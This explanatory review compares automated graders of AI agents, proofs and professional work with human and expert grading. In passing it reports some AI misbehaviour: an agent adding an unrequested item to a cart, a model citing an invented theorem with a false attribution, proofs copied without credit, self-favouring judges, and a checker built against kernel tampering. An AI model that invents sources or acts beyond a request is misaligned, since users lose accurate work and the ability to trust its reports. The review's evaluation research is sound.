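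Akkil and colleagues rewrote the benchmark as 535 tasks with written success criteria and dates that update automatically, then retested Operator. Two researchers reviewed each task and agreed 95.9% of the time. Operator succeeded on 68.6% of tasks, more than 18 percentage points below the published figure. Its success rate ranged from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's site.

The difference is not a signed gap, because the two figures come from different runs on different tasks. The new version drops many questions that a model could answer from memory, and it fails an agent that finds the answer on the wrong website. It also lets a person solve CAPTCHAs, which should help the agent. Most of the researchers work for Emergence AI, which makes a competing web agent. Operator scored below 87% under the clearer rules, but the re-measurement can't show how much of the 87% came from lenient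 grading. Operator is also an old system now.

### A judge built to avoid false passes

Rosset and colleagues aimed to build a judge that almost never passes a failed run. Their Universal Verifier produces two scores. The process score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the agent worked. The outcome score is pass or fail, based on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that did everything right until a login page blocked it can get a full process score and still fail on outcome.

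The verifier works through these steps:

1. A model writes a rubric from the task alone, before it sees anything the agent did. Early versions wrote and applied the rubric in one go, and the criteria tended to fit whatever the agent had done. The criteria must not overlap, so that one mistake costs points only once, and they must not demand things the user never asked for.
2. The model scores the rubric using only the record of the agent's actions, without screenshots. This first score later helps to expose claims that the images don't support.
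3. The model rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion.
4. For each criterion, the program keeps the few most relevant screenshots, and the model extracts the evidence from them.
5. The model decides which conditional criteria apply. If the user wanted organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop had none, only one of the two criteria should count.
6. The model compares the assumptions behind the rubric with what the screenshots show, for example whether the product exists at all.
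7. The model scores the rubric again with the visual evidence, which overrides anything the agent claimed.
8. A separate pass looks for side effects that nobody requested. In one run the user asked only for a comparison of shipping costs, and the agent put the product in the shopping cart.
9. The model gives its verdict on the outcome.
10. For failed runs, the model identifies where the agent went wrong and classifies the errors.

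The verifier can repeat the rescoring, the search for side effects and the final verdict several times each, and take the median or majority result. A typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria needs about 65 model calls.

Better rubrics, the first step, accounted for roughly half of the improvement in agreement with people. One task asked the agent to find a concert on Eventbrite and then songs by the performers on Spotify. The old rubric also required ticket prices and links, and the agent failed with 5 points out of 9. When the new rubric left those out, the agent passed with 5 out of 6.

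To test the verifier, the researchers built CUAVerifierBench, which contains two sets of human-labeled runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model. In-house experts labeled the first set, which has 140 runs. The table gives false passes as a share of the runs that human labelers marked as failed, and false fails as a share of the runs they marked as passed. The reported error rates imply that the labelers passed about 58% of the runs, and the signed gaps are calculated from that figure.

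| Judge | Model behind it | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | +5 points |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | −21 points |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | −10 points |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | −30 points |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | −18 points |

On the second set, the two older judges in their original form had even higher false-pass rates, 60% and 40%. This is why Rosset and colleagues give the rates as at least 45% and at least 22%.

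The Universal Verifier agrees with human graders on 81% of individual runs, compared with 67% for WebVoyager's original judge and 72% for WebJudge with o4-mini. But its near-zero false-pass rate comes with many false fails, so it underestimates Fara-7B's success rate by about 18 points. WebVoyager's judge is much less accurate on individual runs, but its overall success rate is within about 5 points of the human score because its false passes and false fails largely cancel out. A developer who wants clean examples of success for training may prefer a judge with few false passes, but someone who reads its result as a success rate needs to know about the false fails.

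The newer model explains a good part of the fall in false passes. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in WebVoyager's judge was alone enough to cut its false-pass rate from 45% to 10%. The verifier's design lowered false passes further and produced fewer false fails, a combination the newer model did not achieve by itself. The 1% figure may overstate the verifier's accuracy, though, because the researchers refined the design over 32 experiments on this same set of runs.

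The second set is a more independent test. Annotators hired through Browserbase, a company that provides browsers for AI agents, labeled 106 runs on Online-Mind2Web tasks. They first judged each run without knowing the verifier's verdict, then saw the verdict and its reasons and could change their minds. The verifier had a false-pass rate of 5% and missed 62% of the successes when scored against their first judgments. It missed 35% when scored against their later judgments, which the headline comparison uses.

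Annotators changed 34 verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure. Some of these changes were clearly corrections. In one task, the user wanted the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent set the right filters and an annotator initially gave it credit, but the verifier's explanation identified a cheaper car in the search results. In other cases, annotators may have deferred to the verifier because its explanation was confident and detailed, and the study can't distinguish these changes from corrections.

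The claim that the verifier agrees with people as well as they agree with each other holds only for the labels annotators gave after seeing its verdict. Against those labels, the verifier had a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.58, compared with 0.53 to 0.57 between pairs of annotators. Against the labels annotators gave before seeing the verdict, the verifier's kappa was 0.39, compared with 0.57 between annotators.

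Rosset and colleagues also used the verifier to re-score other benchmarks. An agent running GPT-5 had a success rate of 90.6% according to WebVoyager's judge and 71.0% according to the verifier. No person graded these runs. Since WebVoyager's judge tends to be lenient and the verifier strict, the true rate is probably between the two.

### Re-checking failures on scripted benchmarks

Three studies from 2026 examined scripted graders more closely. In July, Dong and colleagues sampled 150 runs that the graders of the five benchmarks described above had marked as failures. Two language models reviewed every run. Two groups of people then independently labeled 104 of the runs, including every run on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or its cause. The other 46 kept the label on which the models had agreed.

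The audit found that 15.3% of the recorded failures were wrong, with a margin of error from 10.4% to 22.0%. In 10.7% of the sample, the agent had completed the task but was marked as failing. Another 4.7% were broken tasks that no agent could have completed.

| Benchmark | Failures audited | False fails | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
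| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

The broken tasks had simple causes. An AssistantBench agent looking for a restaurant got an error on one search engine and a CAPTCHA on the next. An OSWorld task required the agent to display the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery. WorkArena's clean result is consistent with its method, which checks specific database records, so differences in wording are unlikely to affect the score. However, 24 runs are too few to rule out errors.

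The labels were uncertain. Of the 104 runs scored as failures that everyone reviewed, one group of people judged 20.2% to be wrongly scored and the other 13.5%. These runs were unusually hard to judge because the researchers had included every run on which the models disagreed. The models' labels also depended on whether they could see screenshots. The two models found 14 and 10 false fails with screenshots, but only 8 and 6 without them.

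How much false fails lower an agent's score depends on how often the agent fails. If a script passes a share *s* of all runs, and a share *f* of its failures are false fails, those errors lower the score by *f* × (1 − *s*). With *f* at 10.7%, an agent that scores 30% loses 7.5 points and one that scores 80% loses about 2. The loss may not shrink this fast in practice, because *f* tends to rise as agents improve. Better agents have fewer real failures, but the script still can't recognize some of their correct solutions.

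Dong and colleagues did not audit any recorded successes, so they could not find false passes. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, checked both passes and failures on OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of OSWorld. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, on 361 tasks, and the scoring scripts passed 55.9% of the runs. The researchers first reviewed every passing run and found no false passes. Two annotators then reviewed the failures. One found 37 false fails and the other 35, and they agreed on 34.

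Counting those 34 runs as successes raises the success rate from 55.9% to about 65%, a signed gap of about −9 points. They make up about a fifth of the runs that the scripts had failed. The reviewers found no false passes among about 200 successes, which suggests that the true false-pass rate is below about 2%, provided that they judged the passes as critically as they would have without knowing the script's verdict.

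The examples show how narrow the checks were. One task was to change the language of the Chrome browser to Korean. The agent did this with typed commands instead of the settings menu, and the script marked the task as failed. Another task was to identify a mountain in a photo and rename the file after it. The script accepted "Mount Hua" and "Huashan Mountain" but not the agent's "Mount Huashan". In a third task, the user wanted a new column in a table with columns A and B. The agent put it in column D, but the script checked only column C. This case is less clear, since some users would have wanted the new column next to the others.

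*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, October 2026) is the most recent re-check and covers WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 WebArena tasks. They tested GPT-5.5 with a memory aid that tracked its progress, with and without written guidance on using the sites, and with a limit of 15 or 25 actions. People reviewed every failure and changed a verdict only if the records showed that the agent had met the request.

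| Setup | Limit | Passed by scripts | Passed after review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory aid | 15 actions | 49 | 58 | 5.45 points |
| Memory aid and guidance | 15 actions | 49 | 61 | 7.27 points |
| Memory aid | 25 actions | 43 | 57 | 8.49 points |
| Memory aid and guidance | 25 actions | 51 | 63 | 7.27 points |

In total, the reviewers reclassified 47 of the recorded failures (10%) as successes, a share close to Dong and colleagues' figure. The errors also affected comparisons between setups. With the memory aid alone, the agent seemed to complete six fewer tasks when the limit was raised from 15 to 25 actions, but after review the difference was one task.

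These corrected scores have the same weakness as Browser Use's, because nobody reviewed the runs scored as passes. Lù and colleagues' experts rejected 21% of the runs that WebArena's scripts had passed. At that rate, about 40 of the 192 passes in Gan and colleagues' four setups would be false, nearly offsetting the 47 recovered successes. The rate comes from much older models and may not apply to GPT-5.5, but without a review of the passes, neither the size nor the direction of the gap is known.

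### What each type of grader gets wrong

The evidence mostly suggests that scripted graders score agents too low, the opposite of the distortion in coding benchmarks. The clearest case is OSWorld-Verified, where people checked both passes and failures and found the score about 9 points too low. On web tasks, scripts also regularly reject good work, especially when they compare text, but they accept some bad work too. A check of the final state can pass an agent that does nothing if the task's correct result is no change. How much web scores understate performance overall therefore depends on the number of false passes, which two of the three recent audits did not look for, and on how strict the human graders are.

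The contrast with coding may come partly from what the human graders were asked. METR asked maintainers whether they would accept a patch into their project, which brought in standards that the unit tests didn't cover. Lù and colleagues asked annotators whether the agent had reached its goal, which is close to what the scripts test. The annotators recorded unwanted side effects separately, so an agent could cause them and still be marked successful. Rosset and colleagues counted such side effects as failures, and some of the same successes no longer counted under their guidelines. A study that asked users whether they would accept the agent's work, including everything else the agent did, might find more false passes.

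Model judges can err in either direction. Early judges that relied on the agent's own account were too lenient, and high WebVoyager scores from 2024 and 2025 are especially suspect. Later judges that check the agent's claims against screenshots tend to be too strict. Changing a judge's underlying model can be enough to switch it from one error to the other. A judge's score is hard to interpret unless its developers report both false passes and false fails for the agent being tested.

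Developers have since replaced every model used by the agents in these studies. The most recent is GPT-5.5, while the comparison of scripts, judges and experts by Lù and colleagues, which covered five benchmarks, used models from 2024 and early 2025. The faults in the scripts don't depend on the model, since a check that rejects "Mount Huashan" will reject it from any agent. But the size of the gap between automated and human grades does depend on the model, because it varies with how often an agent finds a good solution that the script rejects, or wrongly reports success and the judge accepts the claim.

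## Mathematicians' marking of AI proofs

Mathematicians work mainly with proofs, which are much harder to grade automatically than answers that are either right or wrong. How misleading a benchmark's scores can be therefore depends on whether the benchmark requires proofs or answers.

### Three ways to score mathematics

Many benchmarks require only a final answer, such as a number or formula, which the grader compares with a key. Others require a written proof, which a mathematician or a model judge reads and marks. In a third kind, the AI system writes its proof in a formal language and a program checks every step.

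Graders rarely make mistakes with final answers when the answer key is correct. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) compared a model judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with human experts on 800 answers to olympiad problems. The judge could recognize that "all real numbers except −4" means the same as a key written in interval notation. It passed one answer that the experts failed and failed eight that they passed, so its pass rate was about 0.9 percentage points lower than theirs. The key itself can be wrong, as it was for some problems in the benchmarks FrontierMath and Omni-MATH.

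A right answer can rest on an invalid argument. Suppose a test asks how many regions a circle is divided into when you mark five points on its edge and join every pair with a straight line, with no three lines crossing at the same point inside it. A student counts 1, 2, 4 and 8 regions for one, two, three and four points, assumes the number always doubles, and answers 16. The answer is correct, but the reasoning is invalid because six points give 31 regions, not 32. A grader that checks only the final answer would give this student full marks, while a mathematician marking the proof would give almost none.

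### Right answers and poor proofs in 2025

Luong and colleagues had experts mark complete proofs for the 60 problems in IMO-ProofBench, using the 0 to 7 scale of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Six of the problems came from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), and IMO medalists wrote another 18 from scratch. The table compares the experts' marks with the same models' scores on IMO-AnswerBench, which has 400 final-answer problems.

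| Model | Final answers | USAMO 2025 proofs | Proofs of new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 60.8% | 0.0% | 6.4% |
| o3 | 61.1% | 52.4% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 19.0% | 15.9% |
| o4-mini | 67.9% | 23.8% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 33.3% | 15.9% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 23.8% | 17.5% |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO version) | 80.0% | 69.0% | 61.1% |

The final-answer problems differ from the proof problems and include easier ones, so the drop from the first column to the others does not measure how much final-answer scoring overstates or understates proof ability. Comparing models is more informative. DeepSeek R1 and o3 had nearly the same final-answer score, but on the USAMO problems o3 earned 22 of the 42 available points and DeepSeek R1 earned none.

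Some of the USAMO marks may be too high, because the problems were already public. Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, scored 76.2% on them but 11.1% on the new problems. It gave no answer to three of the new problems and scored zero on them, but full marks on those three would have raised its score to only about 28%.

Models have improved a lot since then. The last model in the table performed at gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lists several open problems that AI solved in 2026. In May OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns distances between points in the plane. In July a mathematician presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. He had found it with Claude Fable 5. The marks from 2025 don't indicate what current models can prove,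 but they show that two models with the same final-answer score can differ greatly in the quality of their proofs.

### Seven model judges and 48 experts

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of whether model judges can mark proofs. It uses more than 1,300 proofs that five models wrote for 272 university-level problems, in fields from number theory to differential equations. Forty-eight experts with doctoral-level training spent over 1,000 hours marking the proofs on a scale from 0 to 1. Two experts marked each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. The experts gave 67.7% of the proofs a mark of 0.9 or more, which counted as a pass.

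Seven model judges then marked the same proofs under the rubric the experts had used and under a stricter one that penalized advanced theorems a student on the course could not simply assume. The table shows the judges' errors under the stricter rubric. The false-pass rate is the share of proofs failed by the experts that the judge passed, and the false-fail rate is the share of proofs passed by the experts that the judge failed. The signed gaps are calculated from these rates and an expert pass rate of 68%.

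| Judge | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | Agreement | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.1% | 3.4% | 74.9% | +21 points |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 59.5% | 6.3% | 76.9% | +15 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.5% | 7.9% | 81.5% | +8 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.1% | 7.7% | 81.7% | +8 points |
| Grok 4 | 39.4% | 10.1% | 80.6% | +6 points |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 34.4% | 11.0% | 81.6% | +4 points |
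| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 16.1% | 77.9% | 0 points |

Six of the seven judges passed too many proofs, even though their instructions were stricter than the experts'. When the judges used the experts' rubric, the gaps were a little larger: 22.5 points for Llama 4 Maverick, 6.4 for GPT-5.2 Pro and 4.5 for DeepSeek-V3.

DeepSeek-V3 has the smallest gap in the table but ranks only fifth of the seven on agreement. It passed about a third of the bad proofs and failed about a sixth of the good ones, and these errors canceled out only because there were roughly twice as many good proofs as bad. If its error rates stayed the same, DeepSeek-V3 would add about 20 points to the score of a model whose proofs experts pass 30% of the time, and take about 11 points from one whose proofs they pass 90% of the time. GPT-5.2 Pro would score the first model about 21 points too high and the second 6 points too low.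 The error rates would probably change somewhat with the model being marked, but the general effect is hard to avoid. Judges like these overstate the scores of weak models more than those of strong ones, so the overstatement should shrink as models improve, and may even reverse.

The size and direction of the error also depended on the field of mathematics. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's average mark was 0.36 too high and Qwen 2.5 Max's was 0.30 too high. In complex analysis, Grok 4's average mark was 0.15 too low and DeepSeek-V3's was 0.14 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts in complex analysis accepted proofs that left out routine steps, while the AI judges marked such proofs down.

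Some AI judges seemed to reward proofs for how they looked. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max gave slightly higher marks to proofs with more mathematical notation, though the correlations were weak (about 0.16). GPT-5.2 Pro did not, but some of its marks were odd in other ways. When a model had failed to respond and its "proof" was just the problem followed by an error message, the experts gave 0, while GPT-5.2 Pro sometimes gave 0.25 or 0.5. In another case, it correctly identified a mistake that invalidated the whole argument but still gave 0.5 for partial progress. Marks this low don't turn a fail into a pass, but they raise a model's average.

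### What a marking scheme changes

AI judges do much better with a marking scheme, which lists the steps of a solution and the points for each. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, measured the effect on 435 AI proofs of competition problems. Five experts marked the proofs out of 7. When two experts marked the same proof, their marks were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time. Six models then marked the proofs with and without a reference solution and a marking scheme. The table shows how many points each model's average mark was above or below the experts'.

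| Judge | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
| o4-mini | +1.57 | +0.95 | +0.31 | +0.76 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 | +1.82 |

Without marking schemes, every AI judge was too generous, by 13% to 37% of the marking scale. Providing the schemes removed more than half of this excess in every case and made o3 and GPT-5 slightly too strict. Part of this improvement may be because the experts had used the same schemes. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly written scheme for the same problems, its marks moved further from the experts'.

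Without either aid, o3 also distinguished less clearly between good and bad proofs. It scored poor proofs (those the experts marked 0 to 2) an average of 1.7 points too high, and it scored good proofs (5 to 7) 0.8 points lower than it did with both aids. This matches the pattern in the university-level proofs, where judges' errors would inflate weak models' scores the most.

The most accurate judge, which Ma and colleagues call ProofGrader, takes the median of five marks from o3 with both aids. Its average mark was almost identical to the experts', and it was within a point of them on 77.7% of proofs. To study its errors, the researchers inspected 50 proofs on which at least two of the five runs were two or more points off. They report an over-crediting rate of 10.8% and an under-crediting rate of 12.2%. These are probably percentages of all the proofs rather than of the 50, because they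 add up to 23%, which is close to the share of all proofs on which ProofGrader was more than a point off.

ProofGrader gave too much credit to proofs that looked complete but depended on a false claim. When such a proof closely followed the steps of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods, ProofGrader could treat a fatal gap as a small omission. It gave too little credit when it deducted points twice for one flaw, required justification for trivial steps, or penalized an early slip that did no harm to the rest of the proof.

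An AI judge may also favor its own proofs. With both aids, Gemini 2.5 Pro marked its own proofs 1.42 points too high and o3's 0.09 points too low, a gap large enough to reverse a ranking. DeepSeek R1 also marked its own proofs most generously, but o3 did not. Gonzalez and colleagues found almost none of this bias in newer judges. The largest effect, for Gemini, was about 0.03 on their scale from 0 to 1.

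### Why a high correlation is not enough

Luong and colleagues also built a judge for proofs, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro with a reference solution and marking guidelines. They tested it on 840 proofs, 60 from each of 14 models. Its average marks for the models correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on the easier half of IMO-ProofBench and 0.93 on the harder half.

Those figures are high, but correlation measures only whether two sets of marks rise and fall together. Suppose experts give three models 20%, 40% and 60%, and a judge gives them 35%, 55% and 75%. The correlation is exactly 1, yet every score from the judge is 15 points too high. A correlation like the one Luong and colleagues found is a good reason to trust the judge's ranking of models, but it can't show whether the scores are too high.

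Averaging also hides mistakes on individual proofs. Luong and colleagues gave several models the harder task of sorting 1,000 proofs into four categories, from correct to incorrect, without a reference solution or guidelines. The categories were about equal in size, so guessing would give 25%. The best model, o3, got 54.0% right. The researchers relied on human experts for their main results, and they recommend the AI judge only as an addition to human checking.

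### Referees for research-level proofs

Olympiad and textbook problems have known solutions that can be used to write a marking scheme, but research problems usually have no known solution. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, gets around this by collecting problems that its contributors have solved in their own research but not yet published. In February 2026, the organizers posted a first batch of ten problems, let anyone try them for a week, and then released the solutions. They did not grade the attempts, so there was no official score.

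*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second batch, for which the organizers ran the AI systems themselves. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three university-built systems that call publicly available models many times. Each system had one attempt at each of ten new problems. Thirty specialists reviewed the 39 resulting proofs as they would for a journal. Two or three of them refereed each proof, without knowing which system had written it.

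The organizers used the referees' reports to put each proof in one of four categories, and the top two counted as a pass. An error called for minor rather than major revisions if the referee would trust a specialist to fix it and would not need to check the correction.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
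| Moonshot (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Seventeen of the 39 proofs passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing proof. On a problem about randomly disturbed heat flow, ProofCouncil found a new argument that impressed the referees. The organizers had chosen problems that several other models failed in earlier trials, so the pass rate would probably be higher on a typical selection. Technical faults also disrupted Momus's run and left ProofCouncil with one fewer submission.

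The failed proofs show why this work is hard to grade automatically. They often covered routine steps in great detail and the difficult one only briefly. In a geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem nearly identical to the statement it had been asked to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem. The paper contains no such theorem. In its heat-flow proof, the model treated a published result that holds "almost everywhere" as if it held everywhere. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have trouble finding this mistake.

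A pass in First Proof meant that the mathematics was right or easy to repair, which is less than a journal would require. Three systems solved another geometry problem by adapting a published proof, in places line by line, without proper credit. The referees passed all three proofs, although they thought a journal would probably reject one of them immediately for this. They found missing or incorrect citations in at least 11 of the 17 passing proofs. In coding, part of the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments arose because correct work is not always acceptable. The First Proof referees were told to put correctness first, so even their pass rate overstates how much of the work was fit to publish.

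The second batch has no signed gap because it did not include automated scores for the same proofs. The organizers also did not mix human solutions in with the AI proofs as a control, although they had the contributors' own solutions, which specialists had already checked. The results therefore don't show how strict the referees were.

The four categories also don't separate an honest failure from a misleading one. On the geometry problem where ChatGPT 5.5 Pro relied on an invented theorem, ProofCouncil clearly described its proof as incomplete, and both proofs were rejected. The organizers planned a third batch for August to October 2026 and expected to use a similar process.

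### Can a model find the errors that referees found?

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) used the referees' reports from the second batch to test automated checking. Its benchmark, FirstProofGradingBench, leaves out one system whose proofs had very many errors, and keeps only proofs whose quality the referees agreed on. That left 13 seriously flawed proofs and 3 correct ones, with 24 separate errors. To get credit for finding an error, a checker must point to the passage and explain what is wrong with it.

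GPT-5.5 first checked each proof. It could search the web for cited results but could not open the First Proof site. In a single run it found 54% of the errors, or about 13 of the 24. About a quarter of the errors it reported were not among those the referees had found.

In their own method, the model first rewrites the proof as a series of short blocks, each with its assumptions, its conclusion and the argument connecting them. The model then checks each block separately, taking the blocks it relies on as correct. In one olympiad proof, for example, a step established that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later step used this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, which is a stronger claim. The model detected the difference once the two statements were side by side in one block.

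Block-by-block checking found 66% of the errors in one run and 71% with repeated runs. The plain judge hardly improved with repetition, which suggests it kept missing the same errors. The share of bad proofs that block-by-block checking would pass may differ from the 29% of errors it missed, because several proofs had more than one error and a checker needs to find only one to reject a proof. Three correct proofs are too few to show how often either method would reject good work, so this test can't give a signed gap.

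The benchmark is also easier than real refereeing in one respect, since it leaves out the proofs on which experts disagreed. Barkallah and colleagues tried the two methods on 100 research papers whose authors later corrected a mistake, using the smaller model GPT-5.4 mini. After eight runs, both methods still missed roughly 40% of the known errors.

### Checking proofs by computer

With formal proof checking, no referee has to judge the argument or decide whether a gap is serious. In Lean, the most widely used system for AI mathematics, the author writes both the statement and the proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, the axioms and earlier results. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement is proved.

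Adamczewski and Bloom used Lean to build a benchmark from unsolved problems. Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website on the problems of Paul Erdős, selected some of the hardest and most interesting of the 652 still open, and these became 68 conjectures in Lean. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one, with $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A checker called Comparator accepts a proof only if it proves exactly the given statement, leaves every definition unchanged and adds no axioms. It then runs the proof through a clean copy of Lean's kernel, in case the AI has tampered with its own copy.

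A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra solved three more, including a 1931 problem that Erdős called perhaps his first serious one. False passes are less of a concern here than on most benchmarks, because one would require a fault in Lean's kernel or in Comparator.

The remaining errors mostly make the score too low. A model may find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean, especially if the argument uses standard results that Lean's library doesn't yet contain. Proving that a conjecture would settle another famous problem earns no credit, although mathematicians would value it. GPT-6 Astra solved a third conjecture during the main test, but the result did not count because the model spent $405 on it.

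The kernel can't check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. In *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI and formal mathematics, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) warn that a Lean translation can be valid code, and even provable, but still change the meaning of the original. Adamczewski and Bloom took the statements of 50 of the 68 conjectures from a public library. An AI system translated the other 18, and Bloom checked each against the original problem.

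Sometimes the original problem is unclear. One Erdős problem, not among the 68, concerns the "density" of a set of whole numbers, which is roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. This share may not settle on a single value as you count higher, so mathematicians also use upper and lower density. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an earlier AI system disproved the conjecture for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the version for lower density is still open. Bloom's website now lists the problem as solved, which required a decision about what Erdős meant that a proof checker could not make.

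Fitting a question into a formal benchmark may also require changing it. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks how many colors you need to color the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same color. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7. Because the benchmark accepts only proofs and disproofs, Adamczewski and Bloom split the problem into three conjectures, one for each number. A system that answers the original question could therefore score three points, while one that only rules out 5 would still score one.

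## Practitioners' grading of professional and scientific work

Patent drafts, laboratory decisions and business reports have no equivalent of a proof checker. Benchmarks of such work often use a model judge instead of a professional, and METR suspected that its finding about coding would also apply to some of them. Several research groups have since had people grade the same work that the model judges graded. Some judges were too generous, but others were about right or slightly too strict.

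### What professionals compare in GDPval

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest range of jobs. Professionals recruited from 44 occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, turned pieces of their own work into its 1,320 tasks. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the product the professional delivered, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file. Each task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

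For 220 of the tasks, other people in the same occupation compared the AI's product with the human one. They saw the request and the files, and ranked the unlabeled products. Each model attempted every task three times and three people graded each attempt, which gives 1,980 comparisons per model. The grading was not perfectly blind, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons.

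This win rate measures how GPT-5's work compared with a human's, not whether it was acceptable, which is what a maintainer judges when deciding whether to merge a patch. When other experts looked at a sample of the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they called its work bad or catastrophic in about 29% of their ratings. In another 23% they thought GPT-5's work was better than the human's, and in most of the rest they found it usable but weaker. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so if the sample was typical, experts would have found only about 18% of its work unfit for use.

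An error in the win rate could still change a practical conclusion. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time a professional would need to try the model first and redo the task if the result is not good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × professional's time

Professionals took an average of 404 minutes to do the work themselves and 109 minutes to review the model's. GPT-5 took only a few minutes. At GPT-5's win rate of 39%, a professional who tried the model first would finish 1.12 times as fast as one working without it. The break-even win rate is about 28%, below which trying the model first would waste time. If the 39% had come from an automated grader that scored GPT-5 11 points too high, there would be no real saving.

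### Why agreement cannot show the gap

Expert grading is slow, so OpenAI also built an automated grader based on GPT-5. Its agreement with the experts was 65.7%, compared with 70.8% among the experts themselves. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if it preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. They defined agreement as the average of 1 minus the absolute difference between two graders' scores.

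Like a simple count of matching verdicts, this measure ignores the direction of the disagreements. A value of 65.7% is compatible with a signed gap (the average of A − H) anywhere from about −34 to +34 points.

By this formula, a grader that tossed a coin would score 50%, so the score of OpenAI's grader is about three quarters of the way from chance to a second expert's score. That is a fair result for a cheap substitute, but it shows only that the grader and the second expert disagree with the first expert about equally often. An automated grader may make the same mistake each time, whereas disagreements between two experts may largely cancel out over many comparisons.

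High agreement is also easy to achieve when one verdict is much more common than the other. Experts preferred GPT-4o's work in 12.5% of comparisons. Leaving ties aside, a grader that always chose the human's work would agree with the experts nearly 88% of the time but give GPT-4o a score of zero.

Something similar happened in *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests how AI agents behave using 107 small benchmarks built from records of real agents at work. Each test case is a record cut off just before the agent did something undesirable, such as leaking a password or repeating a command that had already failed, and the tested model writes the next step. Three other models score that step from 0 to 5 using a rubric for that behavior, and an average of at least 4 is a pass.

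To check the judges, two paid annotators independently scored each of 84 responses with the same rubrics. The panel of judges agreed with them on 81.0% of pass-or-fail verdicts, as often as the annotators agreed with each other. But the annotators passed only 16.7% of the responses, so a grader that failed every response would have agreed with them 83.3% of the time, more often than the panel did.

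OpenAI recommends human experts as GDPval's main graders and does not consider its automated grader a full substitute. It excluded 12 of the 220 tasks from the agreement figures because the automated grader often could not handle them. The grader had no internet access, could run only Python, and lacked some fonts, so some documents looked different to it than to a person. Appearance mattered to the experts, who rejected GPT-5's work mainly for formatting errors. The agreement figures apply only to OpenAI's own grader, so they don't measure grading accuracy in GDPval-AA, the separate version behind many published results.

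### Judges that scored too high

Min and colleagues published enough detail to calculate the signed gap for each judge. Each judge's pass rate in the table follows from two reported figures: the share of items passed by the judge that humans also passed, and the share of items passed by humans that the judge also passed.

| Grader | Average score (0 to 5) | Pass rate | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
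| Human annotators | 1.68 | 16.7% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.02 | 19.0% | +2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.46 | 29.8% | +13 points |
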